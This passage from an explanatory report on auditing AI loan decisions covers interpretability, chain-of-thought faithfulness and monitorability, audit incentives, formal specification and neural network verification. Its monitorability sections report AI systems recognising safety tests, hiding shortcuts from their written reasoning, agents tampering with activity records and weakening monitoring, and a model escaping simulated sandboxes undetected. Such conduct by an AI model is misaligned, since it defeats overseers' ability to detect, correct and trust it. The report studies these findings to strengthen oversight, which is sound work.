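The models had only two billion weights, and the comparison did not include natural language autoencoders. The agents also could not choose their ten cases. A real auditor can usually choose cases, and would change one field at a time and rerun the model to see which fields matter. The benchmark is therefore more informative about audits where reruns are scarce or the facts are hard to vary separately than about audits with unlimited reruns.

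### The laboratories' changes of priority

In 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote of a "tantalizing possibility" that researchers might understand the inner workings of AI before it becomes overwhelmingly powerful. A deceptive model can output whatever people want to hear, but disguising its internal computation would presumably be harder. Nanda replied the same year that this argument holds interpretability to a lower standard than testing, and that superposition, errors in the tools and the difficulty of proving a negative make both approaches unlikely to be highly reliable against a system much more intelligent than people. Nanda would combine several imperfect methods, and admits that predictions about future research are uncertain.

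*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), which Nanda wrote with colleagues at Google DeepMind, announced that the team had given up ambitious reverse-engineering as its main aim in favour of problems where it can measure progress. In one of the paper's examples, from Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misbehaviour in a set of safety tests, partly because it recognised them as tests. When researchers suppressed the internal pattern associated with being tested, misbehaviour appeared in about 8% of cases, which showed that the original result was misleading even though they had no full account of the model.

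A loan audit doesn't need to meet Nanda's standard, because the auditor can often confirm a suspicion by other means. Anthropic's best cases worked this way. In one, a description pointed to Russian, and the faulty training examples confirmed it. If a description of the translator's file mentioned the bank's layout, the auditor could change the layout and rerun the network. The result would be good evidence even if most of the description were false. If the description didn't mention the layout, that would be much weaker evidence that the layout was irrelevant.

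Anthropic's own team has since changed its priorities too. Its main aim used to be a full account of how networks work, but it now concentrates on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Anthropic already runs monitors built on tools that turn its models' activations into text, but the team does not consider these tools reliable enough to be the main line of defence. The work is urgent partly because newer models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only the written text may miss more of what led to an answer.

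## A model's written reasoning as a record of its decision

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text is called a chain of thought. It is in plain language, costs little to store, and can be read without any tools for interpreting activations. Suppose the lender replaces its income network with such a model, which writes this about the translator:

```
Payments arrive in ten of the twelve months.
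Nothing arrives in August or December.
Income with two empty months is not stable.
Answer: no
```

A model's written reasoning looks like a derivation of its decision, and researchers often treat it as one. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o classify 1,000 recent papers that use chains of thought. In 217 of them, a central claim depended on the text being a true account of the model's computation. The same was true of 14 of the 35 medical papers. They argue that nobody should rely on the text in this way without further checks.

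### How it differs from a derivation tree

In a rule engine, the recorded facts and rules fix the answer. Anyone who has them can work it out without opening the applicant's file again. A language model computes each new token from all the text before it, which includes the bank statements as well as the reasoning so far. The file can therefore affect the answer in two ways:

```
Rule engine:      file → recorded facts and rules → answer

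Language model:   file → written reasoning → answer
                  file ────────────────────→ answer
```

The written reasoning would carry the whole decision only if

P(answer | file, reasoning) = P(answer | reasoning)

and nothing in the design of a language model guarantees this. The model can write three lines about empty months and output "no" because of the layout of the statements. It can even write "income is stable" and then output "no", which a rule engine with the lender's rules could not do.

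The steps in the written reasoning are also less well supported than those in the derivation tree, where R3 justifies the step from two facts to a refusal. The network went from "two empty months" to "not stable" without a stored rule for that step. It produced that line by a computation that nobody can read, and the layout may have contributed to it.

Barez and colleagues set four conditions for a faithful chain of thought. Each step must matter, so that replacing it with its opposite would change the answer. The answer must depend on the reasoning. The text must include every critical factor, though not every internal computation. Finally, the steps must be sound by the standards of logic or law. They concede that the last condition is not strict, because a model can reason badly. An auditor would want an accurate record of the reasoning even when it is bad.

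### Planting a hint

To test whether the text leaves out a critical factor, researchers can plant one:

1. Ask the model a question and note its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different answer.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer.
4. Count how often the reasoning in those cases mentions the hint.

Miles Turpin and colleagues ran an early version of this test in 2023. They reordered the options in a prompt's example multiple-choice questions so that the right answer was always in the same position. On new questions, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often chose that position even when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models wrote detailed arguments for the wrong options and never mentioned the position.

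Reasoning models, which developers train to work through problems at length, do somewhat better. In the tests described in Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%, according to Barez and colleagues. In a related case, researchers gave a model a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation that ended in 4, but an analysis of its internal computation showed that it had worked backwards, picking the intermediate value 0.8 because that led to 4.

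Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava caution that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness. A model can also copy a planted answer without reasoning, which makes the answer unusually easy to leave out of what it writes. The 25% figure is therefore weak evidence about problems that a model can solve only by working through them.

Explanations that a model writes after its answer, such as reasons a lender might ask it to supply for a refusal letter, seem to be worse. In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) added a sentence to 2,116 multiple-choice questions saying that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. In three small open models, this raised the share of answers naming that option by 64 to 68 percentage points, from about 22%. When asked why they had chosen it, three of the four models tested gave the expert as the reason in at most 1.8% of cases, and the fourth in 6.4%.

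Eftekharizadeh also looked inside the models for signs that the explanation used the expert's opinion without mentioning it. The strongest candidate was an internal direction that changed the output when altered. But a direction fitted to scrambled labels reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect, so it remains unclear whether the explanation used the opinion.

### Cutting and altering the reasoning

Researchers can also cut the reasoning short or insert a mistake, let the model continue, and see whether the answer changes. If an auditor changes "ten of the twelve months" to "twelve of the twelve months" and the model still answers "no", the answer probably did not depend on that line.

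Models sometimes ignore mistakes in their written reasoning even when no one has altered it. Barez and colleagues give the example of a model that calculates the longest side of a triangle as 16, when it should be 13, and later uses 13 without noting the correction. Its final answer is right, but a reader who followed the written steps would get a different one.

If altering the text changes the answer, the text affects the decision but may still be an incomplete record of it. Suppose one bank's layout makes the model more likely to write about empty months. Those lines lead to the refusal, and changing them reverses it, but an applicant with the same gaps at another bank might be approved. To check for an effect of layout, the auditor has to put the translator's transactions into another layout and run the model again, preferably many times, because its wording and sometimes its answer vary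 between runs.

### A training penalty that reached the reasoning

Developers train reasoning models by rewarding good results, but a model can sometimes earn the reward through a shortcut, such as making a program pass its tests without solving the problem. If developers also penalize shortcuts that appear in the written reasoning, the model can reduce the penalty by writing less about them.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which this happened by accident. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent during training, while solution features that typically indicate shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without access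 to the reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop.

Anyone monitoring the first run by searching for those words would have thought that open discussion of shortcuts, and perhaps the use of shortcuts, had fallen by more than half. If the number of shortcuts rose by 26%, as the signs in the solutions suggest, the number the model didn't mention roughly quadrupled (1.26 × 36.4 ÷ 11.2 ≈ 4.1). The model still mentioned nearly two thirds of its shortcuts.

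A lender could unintentionally make its model's written reasoning misleading. If it penalises the model for writing about an applicant's nationality, the model may stop using nationality, or it may only stop mentioning it. An auditor should therefore ask whether anyone rewarded or penalised the content of the model's reasoning during training. The auditor should also change the forbidden criterion in the applicant's file and check whether the decision changes.

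### Newer models reveal less

The *Technical primer* (2026) from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines monitorability as how well people can tell from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. The monitorability of written reasoning has fallen quickly.

In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* found that models were bad at following instructions about what to write in their reasoning. This was reassuring, because a model that cannot control the text will struggle to hide things in it. But by September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra followed such instructions 60.9% of the time in reasoning chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens. The figure was 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking.

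Models can also do more than before without writing out their reasoning. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report for AISI that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they expected. A Chinese news article, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), cites their finding that GPT-6 Astra, without written working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* used a wider range of tasks and estimated 15 to 40 minutes, though the tasks were so easy for the model that the true figure could be anywhere from 8 minutes to an hour. The same researchers had forecast that models might pass 7 minutes by 2028.

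The trend extends beyond OpenAI. According to 凤凰网科技, Google DeepMind acknowledges that Gemini 4 Argon is less monitorable than its predecessors. OpenAI's agents also wrote noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor was present.

General progress seems to be part of the reason models do more unwritten reasoning. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) finds that models do more of it if they predicted text better after pretraining. Some architecture changes have the same effect. Later reinforcement learning, and training on text from other models, can give a model more control over what it writes. draganover's *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026) collects more evidence that better text prediction is linked to unwritten reasoning, and calls on all leading laboratories to publish their own figures.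 OpenAI expects written reasoning to become less useful for monitoring as models improve.

This is a particular problem for the lender's auditor. A loan officer can probably judge twelve months of bank statements in a few minutes. If the results for mathematics also apply to lending, a current model could make that judgment without writing out any reasoning, and any reasoning it did write might have no influence on its answer.

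### The case for reading it anyway

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommends monitoring a model's written reasoning alongside other methods, while accepting that this misses some misbehaviour and may not remain possible. The case for it is strongest on hard tasks, where a model needs the written steps to keep track of its work. OpenAI has seen no evidence that GPT-6 Astra hides reasoning inside ordinary text, so the risk of evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. Most of the evasion OpenAI found came from tests in which researchers had told the model to evade the monitor. AISI found that models struggle to keep a forbidden topic out of reasoning that runs to tens of thousands of words.

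Written reasoning has also exposed real misconduct. 凤凰网科技 reports that OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with records of their own activity and weaken monitoring of internal work. The agents' reasoning remained transparent in these cases, and the independent evaluator METR found no evidence that they had successfully tampered with that reasoning.

A log of actions alone is not a safe replacement for a model's written reasoning. AISI tested whether models could escape simulated sandboxes (restricted computing environments) while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the most weakly protected sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 without its usual safeguards escaped undetected in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of the runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly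 all escapes that required the most complex actions. The Stack quotes Tomek Korbak, a researcher at OpenAI, as writing that chain-of-thought monitoring "has no good substitute now".

Developers may be able to reverse some of the decline. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra training stage that rewards reasoning that is informative about the model's own output. Researchers had deliberately degraded the reasoning of three models, and this stage made it easier to monitor in all three. Because no monitor takes part in the training, the model does not learn to evade one. But reasoning can predict an answer without giving its cause. If unusual layouts and empty months usually occur together, reasoning that mentions only the empty months will predict "no" very well, even if the layout caused that answer.

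### How the audit rule changes the explanation

The auditor's method can also affect what a model reports. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies models that give each fact in a file an importance score between 0 and 1. The true importance of a fact is the probability that replacing it changes the answer. An auditor estimates this by replacing the fact a few times and rerunning the model, then penalises the squared difference between the estimate and the model's score.

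Suppose replacing the August entry changes the answer half the time, and the auditor reruns the model three times. Then

expected penalty if checked = (report − 0.5)² + (0.5 × 0.5) ÷ 3

The last term, about 0.083, comes from the small number of reruns and applies even to a truthful report. If the auditor chooses which facts to check independently of the report, reporting 0.5 still gives the lowest penalty. But reruns cost money, and a natural way to save is to check mainly the facts that the model reports as important. A model that reports 0 for everything then avoids all checks and penalties, so it scores better than it would with a truthful report. Adding a bonus to the score for each reported fact creates the opposite problem, because the model can then raise its score by naming facts that had no influence.

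Zhang and colleagues propose reserving part of the budget for checks chosen without regard to the report. With two facts like the August entry and a budget for one check, reporting 0 for both carries an average penalty of α × 0.333, where α is the share of the budget reserved for checking a fact chosen at random. Reporting the truth carries a penalty of 0.083, so it is the better choice once α exceeds a quarter. With thirty reruns per check instead of three, an α of about 3% would be enough.

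In tests on four sets of questions, five commercial language models were told the payoffs and almost always switched between staying silent and reporting truthfully as the audit rule changed. The tests do not show that a model would work out this strategy unprompted, and they covered numerical scores, not free-form reasoning. But companies also respond to incentives, and a lender whose supervisor examines only the factors in its documentation has a reason to list as few as possible.

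### What the auditor can use it for

The lender should keep the chain of thought in the trace, because the model produced it. It helps establish what happened, but only if the lender stored the original text and not a summary. It cannot replace the stored inputs and model version, because nobody can recompute the answer from the text alone.

The model's written reasoning suggests possible reasons for its "no" that can be tested, as descriptions of activations do, but the bank's layout may have influenced the answer even if the text does not mention it. The lender also takes a risk if it copies the text into a refusal notice, because both the American rules and the Court of Justice of the European Union require the reasons that actually applied.

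The text is most useful for judging whether the refusal was justified, because the auditor can check its claims against the documents whether or not those claims influenced the model. The bank statements confirm that no payments arrived in August or December. The auditor can then dispute the next line, that two empty months make an income unstable, as a poor criterion for a freelancer with nine clients. If the model had written only "stable income: no", the auditor would have had no criterion to dispute. Withdrawing the criterion might not change the model's answers, so the lender would have to rerun the affected files to find out.

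Written reasoning is least useful for predicting the error rate among future applicants. The lender has to measure that rate on cases where it knows the right answer, and a persuasive argument for each refusal does not add to the number of those cases.

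## Turning requirements into formal specifications

A proof that the lender's system follows the lender's policy needs a specification, which is a requirement written in a formal language, exactly enough for a computer to check. A description of a model's activations cannot provide this proof, and neither can the reasoning the model writes out. Verification means proving that a system meets its specification, and validation means checking that the specification matches what people need.

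### The loan rule in logic

Suppose the lender's written policy is "refuse only if income is unstable and debts exceed 40% of income". In logic this becomes

Refuse → (not Stable) and (Debts > 0.4 × Income)

where the arrow means that if the left side is true, the right side must be true too. A program can easily verify that the lender's rule engine meets this specification. But a system that never refuses anybody would also meet it, because the formula only limits refusals. The rule in the lender's software has the arrow the other way round, and a system that refuses everybody would meet that version. A lender that wants to refuse in exactly these cases needs both formulas. People often write "only if" loosely, so the translator of the policy has to ask what they meant.

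The formula also leaves open which debts count and over what period. The applicant's ratio depends on the answers:

| Debts that count | Income averaged over | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Every loan that ran during the year | Twelve months | 45% |
| Loans still running | Twelve months | 35% |
| Every loan that ran during the year | The ten months with payments | 37.5% |

The sentence can be read in all three ways, and only the first reading permits the refusal. The meaning of "stable" is even less settled, because the formula contains only a symbol for it and the network determines when that symbol applies.

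Small changes in notation can also change what a specification means. Someone might write the condition as Debts ÷ Income > 0.4, which looks equivalent. But Lean defines division by zero as zero, so an applicant with no income would have a ratio of 0% and the lender could never refuse them on this ground.

### Requirements that formalise well

Arithmetic thresholds are easy to formalise once somebody has fixed the quantities. So are access rules, such as "only a loan officer may override the network", and rules about the order of steps, such as "check the debt register before sending a refusal". The last rule becomes "for every refusal sent at time t, there is a register check for the same applicant at some time before t".

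A requirement that gives a numeric range can be ambiguous about whether the end points are included. In *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, Hall and Eiers (2026) had a language model translate safety requirements for dialysis machines several times. One requirement gave a temperature range from 33°C to 40°C. One translation allowed both end points, another allowed neither, and a third allowed 40°C but not 33°C. An engineer can settle this with one decision, if someone notices the ambiguity.

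### Fairness criteria that conflict

Other requirements have several exact definitions, and people disagree about which is right. Suppose the lender has to treat two groups of applicants fairly when it refuses people it expects to default. Three common criteria are:

- Of the people the lender refuses, the same share in each group would have defaulted.
- The lender refuses the same share of future defaulters in each group.
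- The lender refuses the same share of people who would have repaid in each group.

Alexandra Chouldechova proved in 2017 that these criteria conflict when the groups have different default rates, known as base rates. Let p be a group's default rate, v the share of refusals that are correct and d the share of defaulters whom the lender refuses. Among N applicants, the lender refuses N × p × d defaulters. They make up a share v of all refusals, so it also refuses N × p × d × (1 − v) ÷ v people who would have repaid. Dividing by the N × (1 − p) people who would have repaid gives

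wrongful refusal rate = p ÷ (1 − p) × (1 − v) ÷ v × d

If v and d are the same for both groups but p differs, the wrongful refusal rates must differ. The only exceptions are a lender whose refusals are all correct and one that refuses no defaulters. With v = 50% and d = 60%, the numbers might be:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Would default | 200 | 100 |
| Would default, refused | 120 | 60 |
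| Would repay, refused | 120 | 60 |
| Wrongful refusal rate | 15% | 6.7% |

In 2016, ProPublica examined COMPAS, an American tool for predicting re-arrest. It reported that among defendants who were not re-arrested, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have had a higher-risk score. The tool's owner replied that a high score predicted re-arrest about equally well for both groups. Both statements could be true because the two groups' recorded re-arrest rates differed.

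A computer can verify that a system meets any one of these criteria and prove that almost no system meets all three, but it can't determine which one the lender owes its applicants. The lender could instead limit how much each rate may differ between groups, but someone would still have to choose the limits. An auditor who reads that a system is "verified fair" should therefore ask which definition the lender verified and who chose it.

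### Open texture

Some words have no fixed boundary. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart discussed a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule plainly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or a child's electric toy car. Hart called this feature of general words "open texture". Careful drafting can reduce it but not remove it, because lawmakers can't foresee every case and haven't decided what they would want in the others. To decide whether the toy car is allowed, someone has to weigh the peace of the park against the child's enjoyment.

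Whoever writes a formal definition decides in advance which cases it covers, often without anyone noticing. If a car's specification defines a pedestrian as a person walking, it leaves out a worker kneeling beside a manhole. If the definition covers any person on the road, it includes cyclists, for whom the car may need to behave differently.

Decision-makers can also change how they apply an open-textured standard over time. In *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records*, Bae (2026) examined four years of decisions by German health insurers about hospitals that had performed too few of certain procedures. The decisions depended partly on whether there were "justified substantial doubts" about a hospital. Among hospital sites below the threshold, the share that remained entitled to continue rose from 34% to 64%. A program with the right threshold would have missed this change,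 because the standard calls for judgment.

A lender can leave words like "reasonable" as inputs to the formal rule. A named person decides whether an applicant's explanation for two months without income is reasonable and records why, and the rule covers only what follows from that decision.

### Rules as code

Programmers have been translating laws into programs for decades. In 1986, researchers published a version of the British Nationality Act in Prolog, a programming language based on logic. The rules-as-code movement wants governments to draft each law alongside a version that computers can run.

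Exceptions often cause trouble in formalization. In ordinary logic, an exception stated as a separate rule contradicts the general rule instead of overriding it. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (An, Bayless et al.) describes an airline policy that denies refunds to passengers who did not travel on a flight that operated, but elsewhere grants refunds to passengers whom the airline denied boarding. Translated separately, the two rules imply that nobody can be denied boarding on a flight that operates. Catala, a programming language designed for statutes, avoids this by letting exceptions take priority over general rules.

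Different people can translate the same law differently. Bae cites a study in which legally trained coders encoded the Australian Copyright Act differently unless they had first agreed on key terms. If one person writes both the program and its expected test answers, a misreading of the law can affect both and go unnoticed.

Bae therefore compared a program with independent records. The program determines whether a Korean company counted as a small or medium enterprise on a given date, and the records were 10,901 yearly statements by 1,677 listed companies. A transitional clause from 2014 let some companies keep their old status until March 2018. The program agreed with 83–86% of the statements for 2015 to 2017 when it omitted this clause, and with 89–90% when it included it.

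The two readings of the clause differ on whether these companies could claim a further three-year grace period after March 2018. They give different answers for 189 of the yearly statements, 130 of which match Bae's reading. This is evidence of how companies applied the law, but a court could still reject their reading. Robodebt's averaging rule, for example, would presumably have matched the agency's own records very well even though it was unlawful.

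### Checking benefit notices in California

CalFresh is California's food assistance programme. When a county refuses or ends someone's benefits, it has to send a notice explaining the legal basis. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla (2026), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI*, built a system that checks these explanations against the eligibility rules:

1. A language model, OpenAI's o1, translates each provision of the state's eligibility manual into a formula with a fixed vocabulary. The system stores the formula with a citation.
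2. The same model translates the county's explanation, and the system adds the outcome and the facts of the case.
3. An SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of formulas can all be true together, looks for a contradiction. If there is one, the solver returns a small set of rules that produce it.

Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla took 50 cases from the state's public register of appeal decisions, ten each on income, residency, citizenship, resources and student status. They tested each explanation with its real outcome and again with the outcome reversed, so that excessive income, for example, was given as the reason for an approval. The system classified about 98% of the 100 versions correctly, and all its errors concerned student status. It was less reliable at identifying the provisions involved, with F1 scores ranging from 0.51 on income to 0.83 on citizenship.

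A reversed outcome is an unusually obvious mistake. A real notice is more likely to apply the wrong limit or overlook an exemption, and the experiment did not test for either. In the paper's own example, a man in San Diego had a monthly income of $2,678.41. The system compared this with a limit of $2,082, which applies to one category of household. The appeal decision also gives the ordinary limit of $1,354, which the county had used. His income was above both, but the choice of limit would decide the case for someone with an income of $1,700. Under the rules in the appeal decision, households with an elderly or disabled member are also exempt from the ordinary test, but the formula in the example contains no exemption.

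The system also tests only for consistency, so an irrelevant explanation such as "refused because the applicant was born on a Tuesday" might pass if no rule contradicts it. A stricter check would set the explanation aside, add the opposite outcome to the rules and facts, and look for a contradiction. A contradiction would show that the law requires the county's decision on those facts.

Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla accept that welfare law contains open-textured standards that their rules can't fully capture. The same appeal decision includes one, the requirement that counties count only income that a person "reasonably anticipates", which the state defines as income that is "reasonably certain".

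### Commercial checks on chatbot answers

Amazon's cloud company, AWS, sells a similar service for checking what chatbots tell customers. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* describes how language models turn a policy document into variables and rules, which the customer reviews and tests. When the chatbot answers a question, language models translate the answer into the same variables, and a solver determines whether the answer follows from the policy, contradicts it, or could be true or false depending on facts the answer leaves out.

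AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026) advertises "up to 99% accuracy in detecting correct responses" but does not explain how AWS measured this. An and colleagues, most of whom work at AWS, published more detailed results. They ran the service three times on 563 question-and-answer pairs, using policies the service had translated without human correction.

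| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Wrong approvals among all decisions | 10 of 1,689 (0.6%) |
| Wrong approvals among all approvals | 10 of 179 (5.6%) |
| Correct answers that it approved | 169 of 1,131 (14.9%) |
| Decisions that were right overall | 717 of 1,689 (42.4%) |

An and colleagues report 99.4% "soundness", which is 100% minus the first figure. A service that never approved anything would score 100%. The ordinary meaning of "detecting correct responses" is closer to the third row, where the result was 14.9%.

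The low approval rate is partly deliberate. A wrongly approved answer could promise a customer a refund or an interest rate that the company doesn't offer, while an unapproved answer can go back to the chatbot for revision or to an employee. After people spent several hours correcting an airline's refund policy, the service approved 20 of 44 correct answers instead of 11, and its wrong approvals fell from two to none. This test had only 62 answers, and the people correcting the policy had already used most of them.

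An approval covers only what the policy's variables express. AWS gives the example "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note", which might pass if no variable records whether a note is genuine. AWS acknowledges in *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) that the results depend on how well the customer defined the policy.

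Writing rules in formal logic doesn't guarantee that anyone has checked an answer against them. In *VERAFI*, Akinfaderin and Subramanian (2025) translate accounting rules into logic and put them in a language model's prompt as guidance, without running a solver on the finished answer. They report 94.7% factual correctness on financial questions, but this test result doesn't prove that any particular answer complies with the rules.

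### Translations that compile but misstate the source

A formula can be well-formed and still express the wrong requirement, as with the misworded version of Fermat's Last Theorem. *The Signal-Coverage Matrix* (2026) gives other examples from mathematics, such as a reversed inequality or a missing condition.

*Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela et al., 2026) measured how often formal translations compile but misstate their source. Language models translated 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean. An agent based on GPT-5.2, which could use Lean's error messages to correct its work, produced code that compiled for 198 statements (87.2%). Two language models, GPT-5.2 itself and Gemini-2.5-Pro, then judged whether these translations kept the original meaning, and only 131 (57.7% of the statements) satisfied both. Human reviewers examined the 67 rejected translations and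 confirmed that 54 misstated the source, so more than a quarter of the code that compiled was wrong. Lean's error messages greatly increased the number of translations that compiled, but nearly half of the additional ones failed the check for meaning.

Newer models do much better. Zhang and colleagues also tested GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, and a further review found that only 4 of these models' 54 rejected translations were real errors. Most of the other rejections were mistakes by GPT-5.2, which judged the translations. However, textbook mathematics is far more precise than a lending policy. In contract review, *PolicyGuard* (2026) found that language models had trouble turning vague guidance into explicit conditions. Rewriting the guidance more precisely raised their accuracy from 76.1% to 84.4%. A better model will make fewer translation errors, but it can't determine which debts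 the lender meant if the lender never decided.

### Bugs in verified systems

Even a correct specification covers only part of a working system. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, looked for bugs in three research systems that came with machine-checked proofs. Such systems keep data consistent across several computers, even when some of them crash. The researchers found 16 bugs:

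| Location | Bugs |
|---|---|
| Code connecting the verified part to the network, disk and clients | 11 |
| Verification tools | 3 |
| Specifications | 2 |
| The protocols that coordinate the computers | 0 |

The last row is a considerable success for verification, because these protocols are known to be hard to implement and the researchers searched them for mistakes for more than eight months. Most of the bugs were in a few hundred lines of connecting code that relied on false assumptions, for example that a request always arrives in one piece. Nine of the eleven bugs in that code could make a server crash or stop responding. The lender's proof would have a similar gap if it covered the 40% rule but not the code that fetches repayments from the debt register.

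Whenever the underlying prover crashed, one of the faulty tools reported that every program had passed. One specification didn't require the system to carry out each request only once, so the program still passed verification after the researchers changed seven lines to disable its safeguard against repeating requests.

### Testing and approving a specification

Deliberately breaking a program can reveal what its specification omits. Fonseca and colleagues automated this by making random changes to the code and looking for broken versions that still passed verification. The same test works on the lender's "refuse only if" formula. If an engineer changes the program so that it never refuses anyone and the proof still succeeds, the formula is missing half of the requirement.

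Planting errors in the requirements tests whether the formal version is detailed enough to reflect a change. Hall and Eiers altered dialysis requirements in 256 ways, such as removing an alarm condition or changing a limit, and a solver distinguished 249 of the altered versions from the original model. This result doesn't show that the original model was correct.

A solver can also check a specification for structural faults. In the dialysis model, one requirement specified the response to an emergency in which a patient's venous pressure falls below a limit. Another required the pressure always to stay at least 22.5 mmHg above that limit, so in the model the emergency could never occur. *Hybrid AI Patterns* (2026) reports that automatic checks found every structural fault planted in a set of rules. Language models reviewing code and prompts with 64 rules noticed an unreachable rule in only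 two or three of ten cases.

Translating a requirement several times independently can expose ambiguity in it. Hall and Eiers translated each of 64 requirements five times and used a solver to compare the results. Twelve requirements had translations that differed in meaning. For these, the solver gave a concrete case where the translations differed, such as a temperature of exactly 33°C, so a person can decide which result is right without reading any logic. After a language model rewrote the twelve requirements, the translations of each one matched. The new wording could still express the wrong meaning, so an engineer has to approve it.

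In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026) translated 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law into logic, back into English and then into logic again. If the two logical versions differ, at least one step has changed the meaning. Amrollahi and colleagues call agreement "necessary but not sufficient" because the first translation may contain a mistake that the later ones preserve.

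The most direct way to test whether a specification matches what people want is to check it against known cases. The lender could collect applications that its credit committee has already decided, add borderline ones, such as an application with a ratio of exactly 40%, and compare the committee's decisions with the formula's results. The committee should decide the borderline cases before it sees the formula's results.

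Somebody with authority over the policy then has to approve the result. For the lender's own rule, that might be the head of credit. An engineer shouldn't decide alone whether a finished loan counts as a debt. For a statute, an agency can adopt a reading, but a court may overturn it. Whoever approves the formula also has to understand it. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (Vatsa, Hall and Eiers, 2025) tested giving people reviewing changes to computer access rules a readable summary of what the rules allowed. On the hardest part of the task, accuracy rose from 39% to 93%.

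The approval should name the person who gave it, the chosen reading of each disputed term and the alternatives they rejected, so that the translator can challenge the choice of debts as well as the arithmetic. It should also state its date and period of validity. The current text of the Korean decree still includes the 2014 transitional clause, which ceased to have effect in March 2018, and a program that treats all of the current text as in force would still apply it.

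## Proving properties of trained neural networks

A computer can easily prove that the lender's 40% rule meets a specification. The network that answers "stable income: yes or no" is much harder to verify, but it is also a mathematical function with fixed weights, so theorems about it are possible. They usually have this form:

for every input x in a region X, the output f(x) lies in a safe set Y

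Suppose the lender's network reads a short table for each applicant, listing the number of paid months, the number of payers, the average income and any overdraft. X could contain every table with at least eleven paid months and no overdraft, and Y only the answer "yes". A proof covers every table in X, whereas tests cover only the applicants that were tried. A program that searches for such proofs is called a verifier. If the property is false, the verifier may find a counterexample, an input in X whose output lies outside Y. It may also run out of time without a result.

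### Splitting cases and bounding outputs

Many networks consist of units that compute a weighted sum z of earlier values and apply the rectified linear unit (ReLU) function, max(0, z). A unit is active if z is positive and outputs z; otherwise it is inactive and outputs 0. Once the set of active units is fixed, the network reduces to weighted sums, and linear programming, a standard and efficient method, can determine whether any input that activates exactly those units leads to a forbidden output. The simplest exact method repeats this for every combination of active and inactive units. A network with 300 units has 2³⁰⁰ combinations, a 91-digit number.

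Bounding methods avoid most of these cases. They go through the network layer by layer and calculate a range that is certain to contain each unit's value. These ranges are usually wider than the true ones, which is called over-approximation. If the output's range lies within the safe set, the property is proved. Otherwise, the property may still be true.

A network with two inputs between 0 and 1 shows how this can fail:

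```
h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1)
y  = h1 + h2
```

Both differences lie between −1 and 1, so h1 and h2 each lie between 0 and 1, and y lies between 0 and 2. These intervals do not prove that y is at most 1.5. Yet y can never exceed 1, because h1 and h2 are never positive at the same time. The interval method loses this information by treating the two units as if they were unrelated. Splitting the problem recovers it:

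- If x1 ≥ x2, then h1 = x1 − x2 and h2 = 0, so y is at most 1.
- If x2 ≥ x1, then h1 = 0 and h2 = x2 − x1, so y is again at most 1.

Every input belongs to at least one of these cases, so the property holds.

A better bounding method can prove the same thing without splitting. For z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) never rises above the straight line (z + 1) ÷ 2. Therefore

y ≤ (x1 − x2 + 1) ÷ 2 + (x2 − x1 + 1) ÷ 2 = 1

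The inputs cancel because the bounds are formulas in x1 and x2 instead of plain numbers. These linear bounds also become loose in larger networks. Good verifiers therefore calculate bounds first, and if the bounds are too loose to prove the property, they split the problem in two at one unit and calculate new bounds for each half, which is called branch and bound. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) says that bounding methods can make "stupid mistakes" by over-approximating severely, but that they are effective in practice.

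### Why exact verification is NP-complete

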